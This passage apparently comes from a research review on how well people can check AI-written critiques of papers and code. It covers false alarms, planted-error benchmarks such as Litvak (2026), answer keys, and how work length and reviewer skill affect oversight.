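Experts agree so little on which comments are significant that a false-alarm rate for nitpicks would hardly be meaningful. When a reviewer deletes a true but minor comment, one expert may approve and another may not. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a similar split. Researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83%) an AI had flagged in AI papers. Of the confirmed mistakes, the AI classed 76 as substantive and the researchers 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

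Results also depend on how an error is defined. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a test in which an automated judge checked 100 clinical notes for invented content and reported a rate of 35.2% under one criterion and 9.1% under another.

Using the referees' comments as the answer key would not help, because any AI comment that matched none of them would count as a false alarm, even if it was correct. About 26% of AI comments on the *Nature*-family papers matched nothing the referees had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

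Planting errors avoids most of these disputes, but it doesn't measure false criticism of the rest of the work. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Litvak did not measure false criticisms and notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

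### Work that is too long or too hard

None of the experiments varied the length of the work while keeping everything else the same, and few used work far beyond the reviewers' ability. We can therefore only infer how either change would affect the results.

When the work is too long to read in full, reviewers will probably find fewer of the flaws that the AI missed. They can still check comments that point to a specific passage, as long as that passage is enough to show whether the comment is right. Claims that something is missing, or that two distant parts conflict, would be much harder to check.

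Length probably makes it harder to check a holistic grade, more so than an itemized one. A reviewer with a list can check a sample of the items and estimate how many are wrong, which a single score doesn't allow. This advantage would be smaller if the list made people more willing to accept a wrong overall verdict, as it seems to have done in Jain's experiment.

A gap in skill should mainly weaken people's ability to reject false claims. Beck's workers missed most of the errors that required understanding the rules. Reviewers may also approve a critique that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The test material in Recchia and colleagues' study includes arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about what the fault is. Answer keys are also harder to produce for work that requires more skill. Experts in the same study considered only 222 of 319 medical items, and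 120 of 192 items on the constructed language Lojban, reliable enough to use.

The loss of corrections that Shi and colleagues found could shrink or vanish on very hard work without people catching more errors, because people who can rarely spot the AI's errors on their own have few corrections to lose.

Other results don't depend on reviewers understanding the work. Accepting a comment will still take less time than writing one. People who leave a pre-filled list unchanged will still submit its correct comments, so a better AI should raise the number of real flaws they report. They will also submit its false comments, and probably more of them if they can't tell which are false.
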